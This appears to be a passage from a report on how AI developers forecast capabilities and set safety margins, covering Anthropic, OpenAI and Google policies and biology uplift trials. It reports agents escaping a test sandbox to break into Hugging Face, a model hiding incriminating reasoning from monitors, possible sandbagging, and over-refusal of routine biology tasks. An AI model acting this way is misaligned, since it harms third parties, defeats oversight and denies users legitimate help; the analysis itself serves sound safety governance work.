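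This forecast concerns the same model under heavier use, so it is useful for a release decision but does not predict how a successor will behave. It also assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, and an inventive attacker would try to send different ones. Jones and colleagues discuss the alternative of searching directly for requests that cause the behaviour. A search can find cases too unusual to occur in practice, and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

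### Thresholds defined by real-world harm

The AI Digest's survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that cybersecurity would go from low to medium and a 65% chance that model autonomy would, and both did. The median chance that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk would go from medium to high was 30%, and it did too. A single event does not prove a 30% forecast wrong. But a model could reach the high threshold either by developing truly new threats or by giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known kind of threat. Many respondents expected models to struggle with the first and did not expect them to do the second, and they were wrong about the second.

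A benchmark score cannot establish whether a model gives such help, because that depends on who is asking, what else they can find, and where their plans would otherwise fail. Researchers can study volunteers on harmless tasks, but they cannot test the harmful case to check the forecast. Forecasters also have to predict the company's decisions. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the survey's question about it was never resolved.

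Benchmark scores can also rise a lot without a matching change in practical work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how AI performs in real research inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 33 represents a year and a half of progress. METR's own guidance also describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work. A forecaster who relied on the benchmark alone to predict when AI will reach a threshold for automated research could therefore pick a date that is far too early.

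The gap may be smaller for hacking, where a model gets clear feedback on its attempts. For some dangers, a low score could even understate the risk. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can rank models but cannot measure how much better one is than another. For a task such as a scientific breakthrough, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and raising it further would add less. The same applies to an attack that needs to work only once. An increase in the success rate from 0% to 2% could then matter more than one from 27% to 76%.

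### Is a rough upper range enough?

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot reliably predict the specific capabilities of future models. A precursor capability may appear too soon before the dangerous one for a test to be run in between, and they warn that the two may also arrive together because one improvement causes both. Models' growing ability to work unattended could be such an improvement, since it helps with almost every long task. A breakthrough, or just a better elicitation method, could have the same effect.

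A developer could prepare for a level of capability that the next model is unlikely to exceed, without knowing exactly what the model will do. METR's figures show what such an estimate might look like. Starting from a time horizon of one work week, the central forecast is 3.2 work weeks after six months and 10 after a year. If the horizon doubles at the faster rate of every 2.6 months, and today's true horizon is 2.3 times METR's estimate, it would reach about 11 work weeks after six months. So, as a rule of thumb, a developer that wants a cautious figure for six months ahead could use its central forecast for twelve.

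OpenAI has planned in roughly this way. After the jump to 76%, it announced in December 2025 that it would prepare as though each new model could reach High for cybersecurity, and two months later it deployed the first model it treated as High in that area. It had issued a similar warning about biological weapons in June 2025, and it rated ChatGPT Agent High in that area in July. Neither warning required a precise forecast. Both were also easy to make, because OpenAI did not commit to a date or a particular model, and a warning repeated for every new model will eventually be correct.

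Past forecast ranges only partly support the reply. Todd's intervals missed on two of five questions, both times because progress exceeded the upper end. Cotra's January range only just included the outcome. The three doubling times that METR published in January did better. They implied horizons of 19 to 93 hours for November, a range that comfortably included the result. Forecasters who want a safe upper figure would do well to start from the fastest recent trend without adjusting it downward.

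Even a sound estimate of the upper range of the next model's general ability doesn't establish whether it will be able to do a particular dangerous thing. A developer can assume that the dangerous ability will arrive as soon as the general level makes it plausible, but this will cause many false alarms. The forecast alone can't determine how large a safety margin this uncertainty justifies.

The reply is most convincing when a developer can still correct a mistaken forecast. If the danger is misuse by customers, a thorough test of the finished model can reveal an ability the forecast missed, and the developer can withhold the model. Barnett and Thiergart accept this, provided nobody steals the weights first. They do not think it works for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because training the model and using it inside the company could already cause the harm.

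## How do developers set a margin between a test result and a danger threshold?

A developer that cannot predict exactly when its models will become dangerous can act while their test scores are still well below the danger threshold. The gap between the score at which it acts and the threshold is its *safety margin*, which some companies call a safety buffer. The margin has to allow for abilities the test missed and improvements users make later. If the developer will not test its next models fully, the margin also has to allow for how much better they will be.

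### Two testing strategies

One strategy is to test every model fully before releasing it. The result then describes the model customers will get. The developer will test the next model too, so it does not need to forecast how capable that model will be.

The other strategy is to test at intervals. The developer treats a model as safe only if it scores so far below the danger threshold that neither it nor its successors are likely to reach the threshold before the next round of tests. Between rounds, the developer can release updates without fully testing each one.

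When a developer plans to test every final model, the launch date can limit the time for testing. OpenAI, which seemed to follow this strategy in 2024, rushed its tests of GPT-4o to avoid delaying the release. It then tested its reasoning model o1 on an earlier, weaker checkpoint, presumably to avoid another rush. This checkpoint did worse on some capability tests than o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, so the results were a poor guide to what the finished o1 could do. OpenAI needed a margin to account for the training that came after the tests, but a plan to test each final model does not include one.

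Testing at intervals frees evaluators from launch deadlines. It also suits dangers that begin before release, such as theft of the weights. But the margin depends on a forecast of how fast models will improve. If they improve faster than expected, the developer may unknowingly release a dangerous one between two rounds of tests.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic planned a full round of tests for every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. The tests were supposed to trigger a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the danger level. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning in one round could have four times the effective compute by the next. That left a further 1.5-fold increase (6/4) as the margin for finishing the tests and responding.

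Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) reports that it had finished its latest tests three days late, which gave its teams time to improve their elicitation. A bigger problem was that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish a sixfold buffer, because it had no technique that could predict one with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities grew fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

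The October 2024 revision dropped the sixfold figure and lengthened the interval from three months to six. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. The longer interval helps because a test that misses less needs a smaller allowance for what it missed. But models also improve more in six months than in three, so the part of the margin that covers growth should have become larger, yet Anthropic stopped specifying its size.

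Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used informal forecasts instead of a fixed numerical margin. Testers had to estimate how much further training and better elicitation would raise a model's scores before the next round of testing. They also had to leave a margin in case someone improved the model after the test, either through Anthropic's fine-tuning service or after stealing the weights. Anthropic acknowledged that these effects were very difficult to estimate. If testers could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it.

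The 2025 policy also allowed a shorter interval instead of a wider margin. If a model was just below a threshold, the executive responsible for the policy could allow less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until stronger protections were ready. This is sensible when nobody knows how large the margin should be, because a shorter interval leaves less growth to forecast.

For AI research, Anthropic used easier tasks as an early warning. If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic considered both of its thresholds for automated AI research ruled out. This margin shrank quickly, and by November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon inside that range. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took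 more subjective judgement than it would like.

### How long a fourfold interval lasts

An interval in effective compute can be converted into time if the rate of growth is known. Anthropic's 2026 policy includes an illustration in which a developer uses three times as much computing each year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. An increase by a factor of K then takes

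12 × ln K / ln 9 months

For K = 4, this is about 7.6 months. If two years of growth happen in one, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and every interval is half as long.

| Increase in effective compute | Time at 9-fold yearly growth | Time at 81-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (left for responding) | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |
| 4-fold (test interval) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
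| 6-fold (the 2023 buffer) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months, so a sixfold buffer would comfortably last from one six-monthly test to the next. If the pace of progress doubled, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months, and the buffer would run out in less than five months. The ninefold figure is only an example, but a doubling is realistic, since METR has already estimated one at Anthropic on a different measure.

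Scheduling tests by effective compute instead of by date partly corrects for this, because faster progress then brings the next test forward.

### Risk Reports every three to six months

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now relies mainly on a regular schedule. Under the version in force since July, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated AI research than those it has already reported on. The report describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication.

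Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds. These analyses should catch some of the growth that a fixed schedule would miss. However, Anthropic itself decides what counts as significant, and the policy no longer sets a multiple such as four.

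The larger change was that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, gives the company's two main reasons. Anthropic argued that a company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to less careful rivals. It also said that the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger very costly protections or a pause.

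The second reason applies to safety margins too. A wide margin triggers the burdensome steps earlier, when the model may still be harmless, so staff have more reason to argue that a worrying score doesn't count. Separating the report from the response could make the reports more honest. It also means a report can describe a serious risk without obliging Anthropic to stop.

Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite rather negatively, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the pause. They became more positive after a closer look, partly because the reports cover internal models and explain why the company decided to go ahead. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic originally had to get outside review only for a heavily redacted report on a model that had crossed the very high threshold for automated AI research.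 Since April 2026, it must also arrange a review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the policy, asks for one. They also point out that Anthropic used to specify protections for two levels beyond its current models and now does so only for the next one. If models pass through a level in a few months, that leaves little time to design protections for the level after it.

The threshold for automated AI research has also moved later. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company sees or expects the pace of progress to double, probably because of AI. Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure. If it recognises the change only once progress has doubled, it will have half the time it had planned for every later step.

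### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) combines the two strategies. Google fully assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, except for low-risk uses such as a trial with a few trusted testers. It assesses a later version only if it is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. A model far below the danger level can therefore improve a good deal before Google must repeat the assessment.

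Google's staff decide whether to repeat the full assessment by comparing new checkpoints with the last fully assessed one, using features such as size and scores on general benchmarks. They may also run shorter, automated versions of the dangerous-capability tests.

Google creates a margin by setting *alert thresholds* below its critical capability levels. An alert threshold is designed to show that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Testers try to give the model suitable scaffolding and computing power, so that the result reflects the systems people are likely to build with it. If progress speeds up and the margin no longer seems adequate, Google may test more often or change the alert threshold.

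When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google studies how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response. This usually means stronger safeguards, but Google may instead adjust the alert threshold if it decides the model is still far from danger. Adjusting it can be reasonable, because a test sometimes turns out to be much easier than the harmful task it represents. But a company in a hurry could use the same rule to avoid acting, and the framework gives no buffer size that outsiders could use to check the decision.

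Google sees less need for caution in tests of AI research ability than in tests of whether a model can help with weapons or hacking. Criminals or states might work much harder than Google's testers to get that help, so the weapons and hacking tests have to allow for abilities the testers did not find. Google does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work.

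This is a good argument for a smaller allowance for elicitation, at least if the model is not holding back, but it does not address growth between assessments. Google's first critical level for AI research applies when a model has already helped to speed up AI progress substantially. Data on the company's own progress can confirm that this has happened, but advance warning requires a measure that changes earlier, such as the length of research tasks that models can finish.

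### OpenAI's lower bound

OpenAI still relies mainly on testing each model. OpenAI (2023) listed forecasting among the aims of its first framework, but the current version, from April 2025, has no fixed interval or numerical buffer. In May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal obligations, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that this framework was still the basis of its approach.

OpenAI gives each automated test an *indicative threshold*, a score set in advance that suggests a model may have reached High or Critical. If a model stays below it, the company's safety advisers can decide that no further action is needed. If the model reaches it, they can call for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies or red-teaming by experts. The margin is how far OpenAI sets the indicative threshold below the score a truly dangerous model would get.

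OpenAI tries to measure the highest score an attacker could get from the model. Testers use the model's most capable settings, a version that rarely refuses and the best scaffolding available. They also fine-tune the model if the company plans to publish the weights. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's true ability. It says it accounts for the remaining uncertainty, watches for new elicitation techniques and retests when necessary, but it does not say how far above the score it assumes that ability to be.

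Some of OpenAI's rules do take expected capabilities into account. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, staff start work on safeguards before the company formally decides that the model has crossed it. OpenAI can also choose a checkpoint to test during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release, and it treats a model that it expects to reach Critical with extreme caution. In August 2026, OpenAI acted on Astra before releasing it, when it could not rule out Critical for the model.

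Other rules are based on the assumption that capabilities will change little. If OpenAI fine-tunes a model that is below its High threshold, or distils it (trains a smaller model to imitate it), the new model normally needs no additional safeguards unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. The main protection is then the distance between the original model's score and the threshold, so the lack of a stated margin matters most for these models.

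*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post on the 2025 version, describes the framework as more sensibly structured than before but still a weak commitment, because the sections on safeguards do not specify how confident OpenAI must be that they work. The same criticism applies to the capability tests, which do not specify how confident OpenAI must be that a model is below a threshold.

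### What outsiders can check

The table summarises how the rules have changed.

| Policy | When a full assessment is due | Stated margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold in effective compute |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | After a fourfold increase, or six months of other improvements | No fixed size; informal forecasts |
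| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before each frontier release and after major changes | Indicative thresholds; no fixed size |
| Google, April 2026 | Before a new frontier model's first release and after substantial improvements | Alert thresholds; no fixed size |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months, plus extra analyses | No fixed size |

Only the oldest policy sets a number for the margin, and Anthropic found that it could not show it was meeting that number. A false number would be worse than none if it made people overconfident. But without a number, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has quietly reduced its margin.

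In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies' policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. They also want each threshold to come with a measurable standard for the safeguards it triggers. On their 65 weighted criteria, the policies scored from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

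These scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a vague policy would do badly. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Readers of Anthropic's change log can at least see when and why the company dropped the sixfold buffer.

### A worked example

To see how a developer could calculate a margin, suppose that a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 100 hours. The developer believes that better elicitation today would raise the measured horizon by a factor of 1.5, and that tools and scaffolding invented after release will eventually double it. The developer runs full tests every six months, and the time horizons of its new models double every four months.

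The alert threshold is the danger level divided by the factors that apply. If the developer publishes the weights of the model it tested, it has to allow for weak elicitation and later improvements:

100 / (1.5 × 2) ≈ 33 hours

If it hosts its models and releases successors without full tests until the next round, it has to allow for weak elicitation and six months of progress. Six months is one and a half doublings, so the growth factor is 2^(6/4), or about 2.83:

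100 / (1.5 × 2.83) ≈ 24 hours

The best models of November 2026, with horizons of about one work week, would be above both thresholds.

Multiplying all three factors gives about 8.5 and an alert threshold of 12 hours, but it could count some gains twice. The four-month doubling time comes from tests of successive models, each with the tools and scaffolding available at the time. If a new scaffold appears in March and the developer uses it to test a new model in April, the scaffold's benefit is already part of the measured trend. Developers also train methods such as step-by-step reasoning into later models, so a gain that began as an enhancement can be counted again as progress between models. The elicitation factor can also overlap with the trend if scores rise partly because testers have become better at drawing out what models can do.

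The full product is appropriate only if the developer publishes the weights of an untested successor six months from now. Other people will keep improving that model after its release, and the trend up to the release does not include those gains. The allowance of 2 then covers a later period than the growth factor, with no overlap. A developer that plans such a release needs the 12-hour threshold, or preferably a full test first.

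The alert threshold depends heavily on the length of the interval. The next table shows the threshold for a hosted series of models, with the danger level fixed at 100 hours and the elicitation factor at 1.5.

| Doubling time | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months | Tests every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 33 hours | 17 hours | 4 hours |
| 4 months | 40 hours | 24 hours | 8 hours |
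| 7 months | 50 hours | 37 hours | 20 hours |

The highest and lowest thresholds differ by a factor of 1.5 with tests every three months and by almost five with yearly tests. A developer that is unsure how fast its models are improving can therefore gain more from testing often than from debating the right doubling time. If full tests take too long, it could run quicker automated tests in between and keep the full tests for models that come near the alert threshold.

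These thresholds still leave no time to respond. A model that scores 23 hours in one round does not trigger the 24-hour alert, and its successor could be almost at the danger level by the next round. If the developer needs three months to build safeguards, it has to allow for three more months of growth, a factor of about 1.7, which lowers the alert threshold from 24 hours to 14. Anthropic's original plan included such an allowance, because its buffer was wider than its test interval.

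The evidence for every number in this calculation is weak, so the example is most useful for checking whether a developer's claims are consistent. A developer cannot say that a model at half the danger level has enough margin if it also says that its elicitation gap is small, its models double their horizon every four months and it tests twice a year.

### A shared limit measured by perplexity

So far, each company has chosen its own thresholds and margins. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on them. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the proposal, companies would set a series of limits on their models' capabilities and need adequate safeguards before moving past each one.

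The proposed yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. As Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported a week earlier, he wants companies to share a measure called *perplexity*. It is another way of expressing the loss used in scaling laws. If L is a model's average loss for each token of text, its perplexity is

e^L

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose between eight equally likely ones. Lower values are better. Pachocki suggested that companies use loss and other measurements to set shared limits, and not cross a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

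Loss is easier to predict than most dangerous-capability scores, so a company could know in advance that its next model would cross a limit, and start on the safeguards while still planning it. Loss also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on training compute alone would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a commentator from METR who doubts that it is exactly the right one but prefers it to compute alone, because more efficient use of compute accounts for much of the recent acceleration.

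Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. He objected to using it as a limit because it misses much of what makes current models capable, companies could easily game it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

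The first objection is the most serious. Pretraining loss measures the model before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code, solve scientific problems or work as an assistant, so two models with the same loss can have very different abilities. Even a single model can do much more with a larger token budget, as AISI's hacking tests showed. A margin measured in loss would then stay the same even as the danger grew.

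Losses are also hard to compare between companies. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. To share a limit, companies would have to measure loss on the same texts. They would also have to keep those texts out of their training data, since a model that had already seen them would get a lower loss without being more capable, and a company could evade the limit by training its model to do badly on them.

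The third objection is that a company close to the limit could stop the first stage of training early and spend the computing on reinforcement learning instead. Its models' capabilities would then keep growing in a way that the agreed measure could not detect. The other measurements Pachocki refers to might solve this, but they would have to cover the skills that reinforcement learning adds, which are harder to forecast.

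Anthropic had the same difficulty in setting its own test intervals. In its 2025 policy, it planned to track effective compute by measuring how well a model performed during pretraining on data relevant to its danger thresholds. It had no such measure for gains from fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding, so it used elapsed time for those and required a new assessment after six months. An agreement based on perplexity could also require new capability tests after a fixed number of months, even if a company's loss had not changed.

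## Is it costlier to take precautions too early or too late?

How wide a safety margin should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A developer that acts early will sometimes pay for safeguards its model did not need, and its customers will face refused requests and delays. A developer that acts late may discover a dangerous ability only after someone has misused it or stolen the weights. Supporters of testing with future models in mind usually think acting late is far worse, but supporters of testing the present model reply that the harm from acting early is certain, while the danger is only a forecast. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have had to decide several times before the evidence was complete.

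### Reasons to act before the danger is certain

Strong safeguards take months to design, build and test. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said its models had so far been safe to deploy because they were not capable enough to cause severe harm, even without safeguards. It expected that to change soon, and thought that building reliable safeguards would take much more company-wide planning than measuring capabilities had.

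Because nobody can recall published or stolen weights, security also has to be in place before the tests are conclusive.

Testing a dangerous model can itself do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings in the weeks before. In late June, for example, on-call staff looked into an alert and decided the evaluation could continue. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also broke into real systems during tests before release.

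Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* explains that OpenAI had switched off its customer safeguards for the test. Testers usually have to do this to see everything a model can do, so a thorough capability test relies heavily on a secure test environment. Even a developer that plans to wait until a test reveals a danger therefore has to prepare for that danger before the test starts.

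### What needless precautions cost

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, so a developer that acts on forecasts will sometimes protect against abilities its model does not have. Users then lose legitimate help and get no extra safety.

Wintermute et al. (2026) measured how much help biologists lose when AI agents refuse tasks. They gave agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that looked like real research but concealed a biological hazard. Across sixteen combinations of model and software, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused routine tasks about as often as hazardous ones, or more often. Most refusals came from the provider's filters, before the agent started reasoning about the task.

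LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a company blog post about the same benchmark, argues that these refusals disrupt legitimate work and make biologists trust AI tools less. LatchBio sells software to biologists, so it has a commercial interest in fewer refusals. The hazardous tasks were also disguised, and the same filters may be much better at stopping undisguised ones. Even so, a filter that blocks routine work as often as hidden hazards causes its users a lot of disruption for the harm it prevents.

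Repeated false alarms could also make a developer's staff trust it less. If several warnings come to nothing, the next team that asks for a delay will find it harder to get one. There is little direct evidence of this at AI companies so far, partly because it is hard to prove that an alarm was false. For example, nobody can ethically test whether a model would have helped someone build a biological weapon.

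Safeguards designed for an expected model may not suit the real one. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It found that GPT-6 Astra could control this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it, so a monitor tuned to Sol would probably miss more of Astra's misbehaviour. OpenAI had also partly misjudged where the danger would arise. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its monitoring before the Hugging Face incident focused on internal use and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest activities. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

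### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision, May 2025

Anthropic made the first of these decisions about AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections in its policy. The policy required them if a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if Anthropic could not yet rule this out with enough margin.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below the threshold that it did not need stronger protections. But it had improved on some tasks that stood in for biological weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold soon. Anthropic therefore decided to protect its next top model whether or not tests showed a need. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before it had to rely on them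 and expected to need several rounds of improvement to get them right.

Claude Opus 4 followed in May. It did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside red-teamers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic still did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold, and noted that deciding this takes longer as models get closer to a threshold. Anthropic launched Opus 4 under ASL-3 anyway. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had improved less and did not get the same protections.

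The main change for customers was a set of *classifiers*, separate language models that monitored Claude's inputs and outputs and blocked a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One required a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. Another limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them, which would slow a thief down because the weights are large.

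Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests and to require moderately more computing. Vetted customers could get exemptions. About 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, just above the 5% minimum the company had anticipated. Anthropic did not publish a total cost, so it is hard to judge whether the precautions were good value.

Anthropic could hardly have built all these safeguards from scratch in the three months between the two models. It had paid outsiders to attack an earlier version of the classifiers in 2024, published its research on them in January 2025, and tested the new ones with Claude 3.7 Sonnet before Opus 4 was ready. This partly answers the worry about designing safeguards for a model that doesn't exist yet, because a filter outside the model or a limit on outbound data can protect a successor without a complete redesign.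 Refusal training, however, has to be repeated for each new model.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* says that the company might remove or adjust the measures if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. This option limited the burden on customers if the measures proved unnecessary, though Anthropic could not recover the engineering time.

However, the preparation covered only one level. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical forum post, points out that in 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to the post, the policy in force in May 2025 did not publicly define ASL-4, although Anthropic had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 protections. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

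### OpenAI's warnings in 2025

OpenAI made a similar decision about biology a month later. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) rejects waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It also acknowledges that OpenAI's capability tests rely on hard-to-check assumptions about how people would make biological weapons and cannot definitively predict misuse. OpenAI treated this uncertainty as a reason to prepare, though a sceptic could as easily take it as a reason to doubt that the precautions were needed.

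OpenAI had already applied early versions of the safeguards to o3, which was still below High. They included monitors that blocked suspicious answers and referred some cases to human reviewers. OpenAI used the experience to improve the monitors and fix problems in the review process. Users of o3 therefore bore some of the inconvenience of safeguards meant for a later model, but OpenAI could correct its mistakes while a dangerous request that the monitors missed was unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

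The forecast came true within about a month, at least by OpenAI's own judgement, when the company released ChatGPT agent in July. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes ChatGPT agent as the first model the company treated as High in biology. But a company can treat a model as High as a precaution, without proof that the model gives novices that much help.

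In December 2025, OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach the High capability level in cybersecurity. This was harder to prepare for because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge, so the company could not simply train models to avoid the subject. It planned a programme to give vetted defenders more access than ordinary customers, along with monitoring that could block an answer or pass a request to a less capable model.

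Much of this precaution was preparation, which burdens users little if the forecast is wrong. OpenAI treated a model as High two months later, in February 2026, and strengthened its cyber safeguards with each release after that. The December plan was therefore early by a few months at most.

### Did the biology precautions come too early?

The best evidence on this comes from a laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025 they recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet and AI models. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five harmless tasks that together imitated making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no protocols,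 and had to work out which materials to use.

The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers turned off. The trial therefore tested roughly the help that the ASL-3 safeguards were meant to block.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but even this narrowly missed statistical significance.

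Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so AI does seem to have helped people get further, even though few finished.

These results somewhat support the view that the precautions came early. Biology experts and people with strong forecasting records had expected the success rate to more than double, from 12% without AI to 27% with it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The AI models often recommended the wrong reagents or DNA sequences, and the novices could not always tell. A developer that judged the danger only by its models' scores on biology questions would have overestimated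 how much the models helped.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a very different result from comparing novices with and without AI on biology tasks that they could do at a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, but the two groups scored about the same on a set of long written questions on virology. The models evidently helped novices much more with questions and code than with laboratory work, which also takes practice and manual skill.

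Hong and colleagues' null result does not rule out that the models gave dangerous help, because so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

The trial also did not measure the most help the models could give. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. A determined group could take longer than eight weeks, recruit someone with laboratory experience, or connect the models to specialised tools. But a real project would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did for its participants. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

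The result also concerns only the models of mid-2025. Some of the obstacles it revealed may last, such as the difficulty of learning sterile technique from text, but others, such as wrong DNA sequences, are model errors that a successor could stop making. We can infer little about how much a model released a year later would help novices from evidence that Claude Opus 4 gave them only modest help.

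On balance, the trial makes it more likely that Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 earlier than necessary, but it cannot establish by how much. The results appeared in February 2026, nine months after the launch, too late to guide the decision. If Anthropic had waited for them before adding its classifiers, customers would have had the unprotected model for those nine months, and whether it needed the classifiers would still have been uncertain.

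### Astra, August and September 2026

Companies can test a model's hacking ability much more directly than its ability to help with weapons, and OpenAI's decision about Astra was correspondingly faster. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that by then Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, limiting it in April to chosen technology and cybersecurity companies. This kept the model from most attackers while still letting some defenders use it.

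OpenAI was tightening its security after the Hugging Face incident when it ran new tests on Astra, which had played no part in that incident. After a few days of evaluations, it decided on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. It introduced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, limits on Astra's access to networks and tools, encryption of the weights and monitoring of everything the model did as an agent. Internal work with Astra that did not meet these controls had to stop. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

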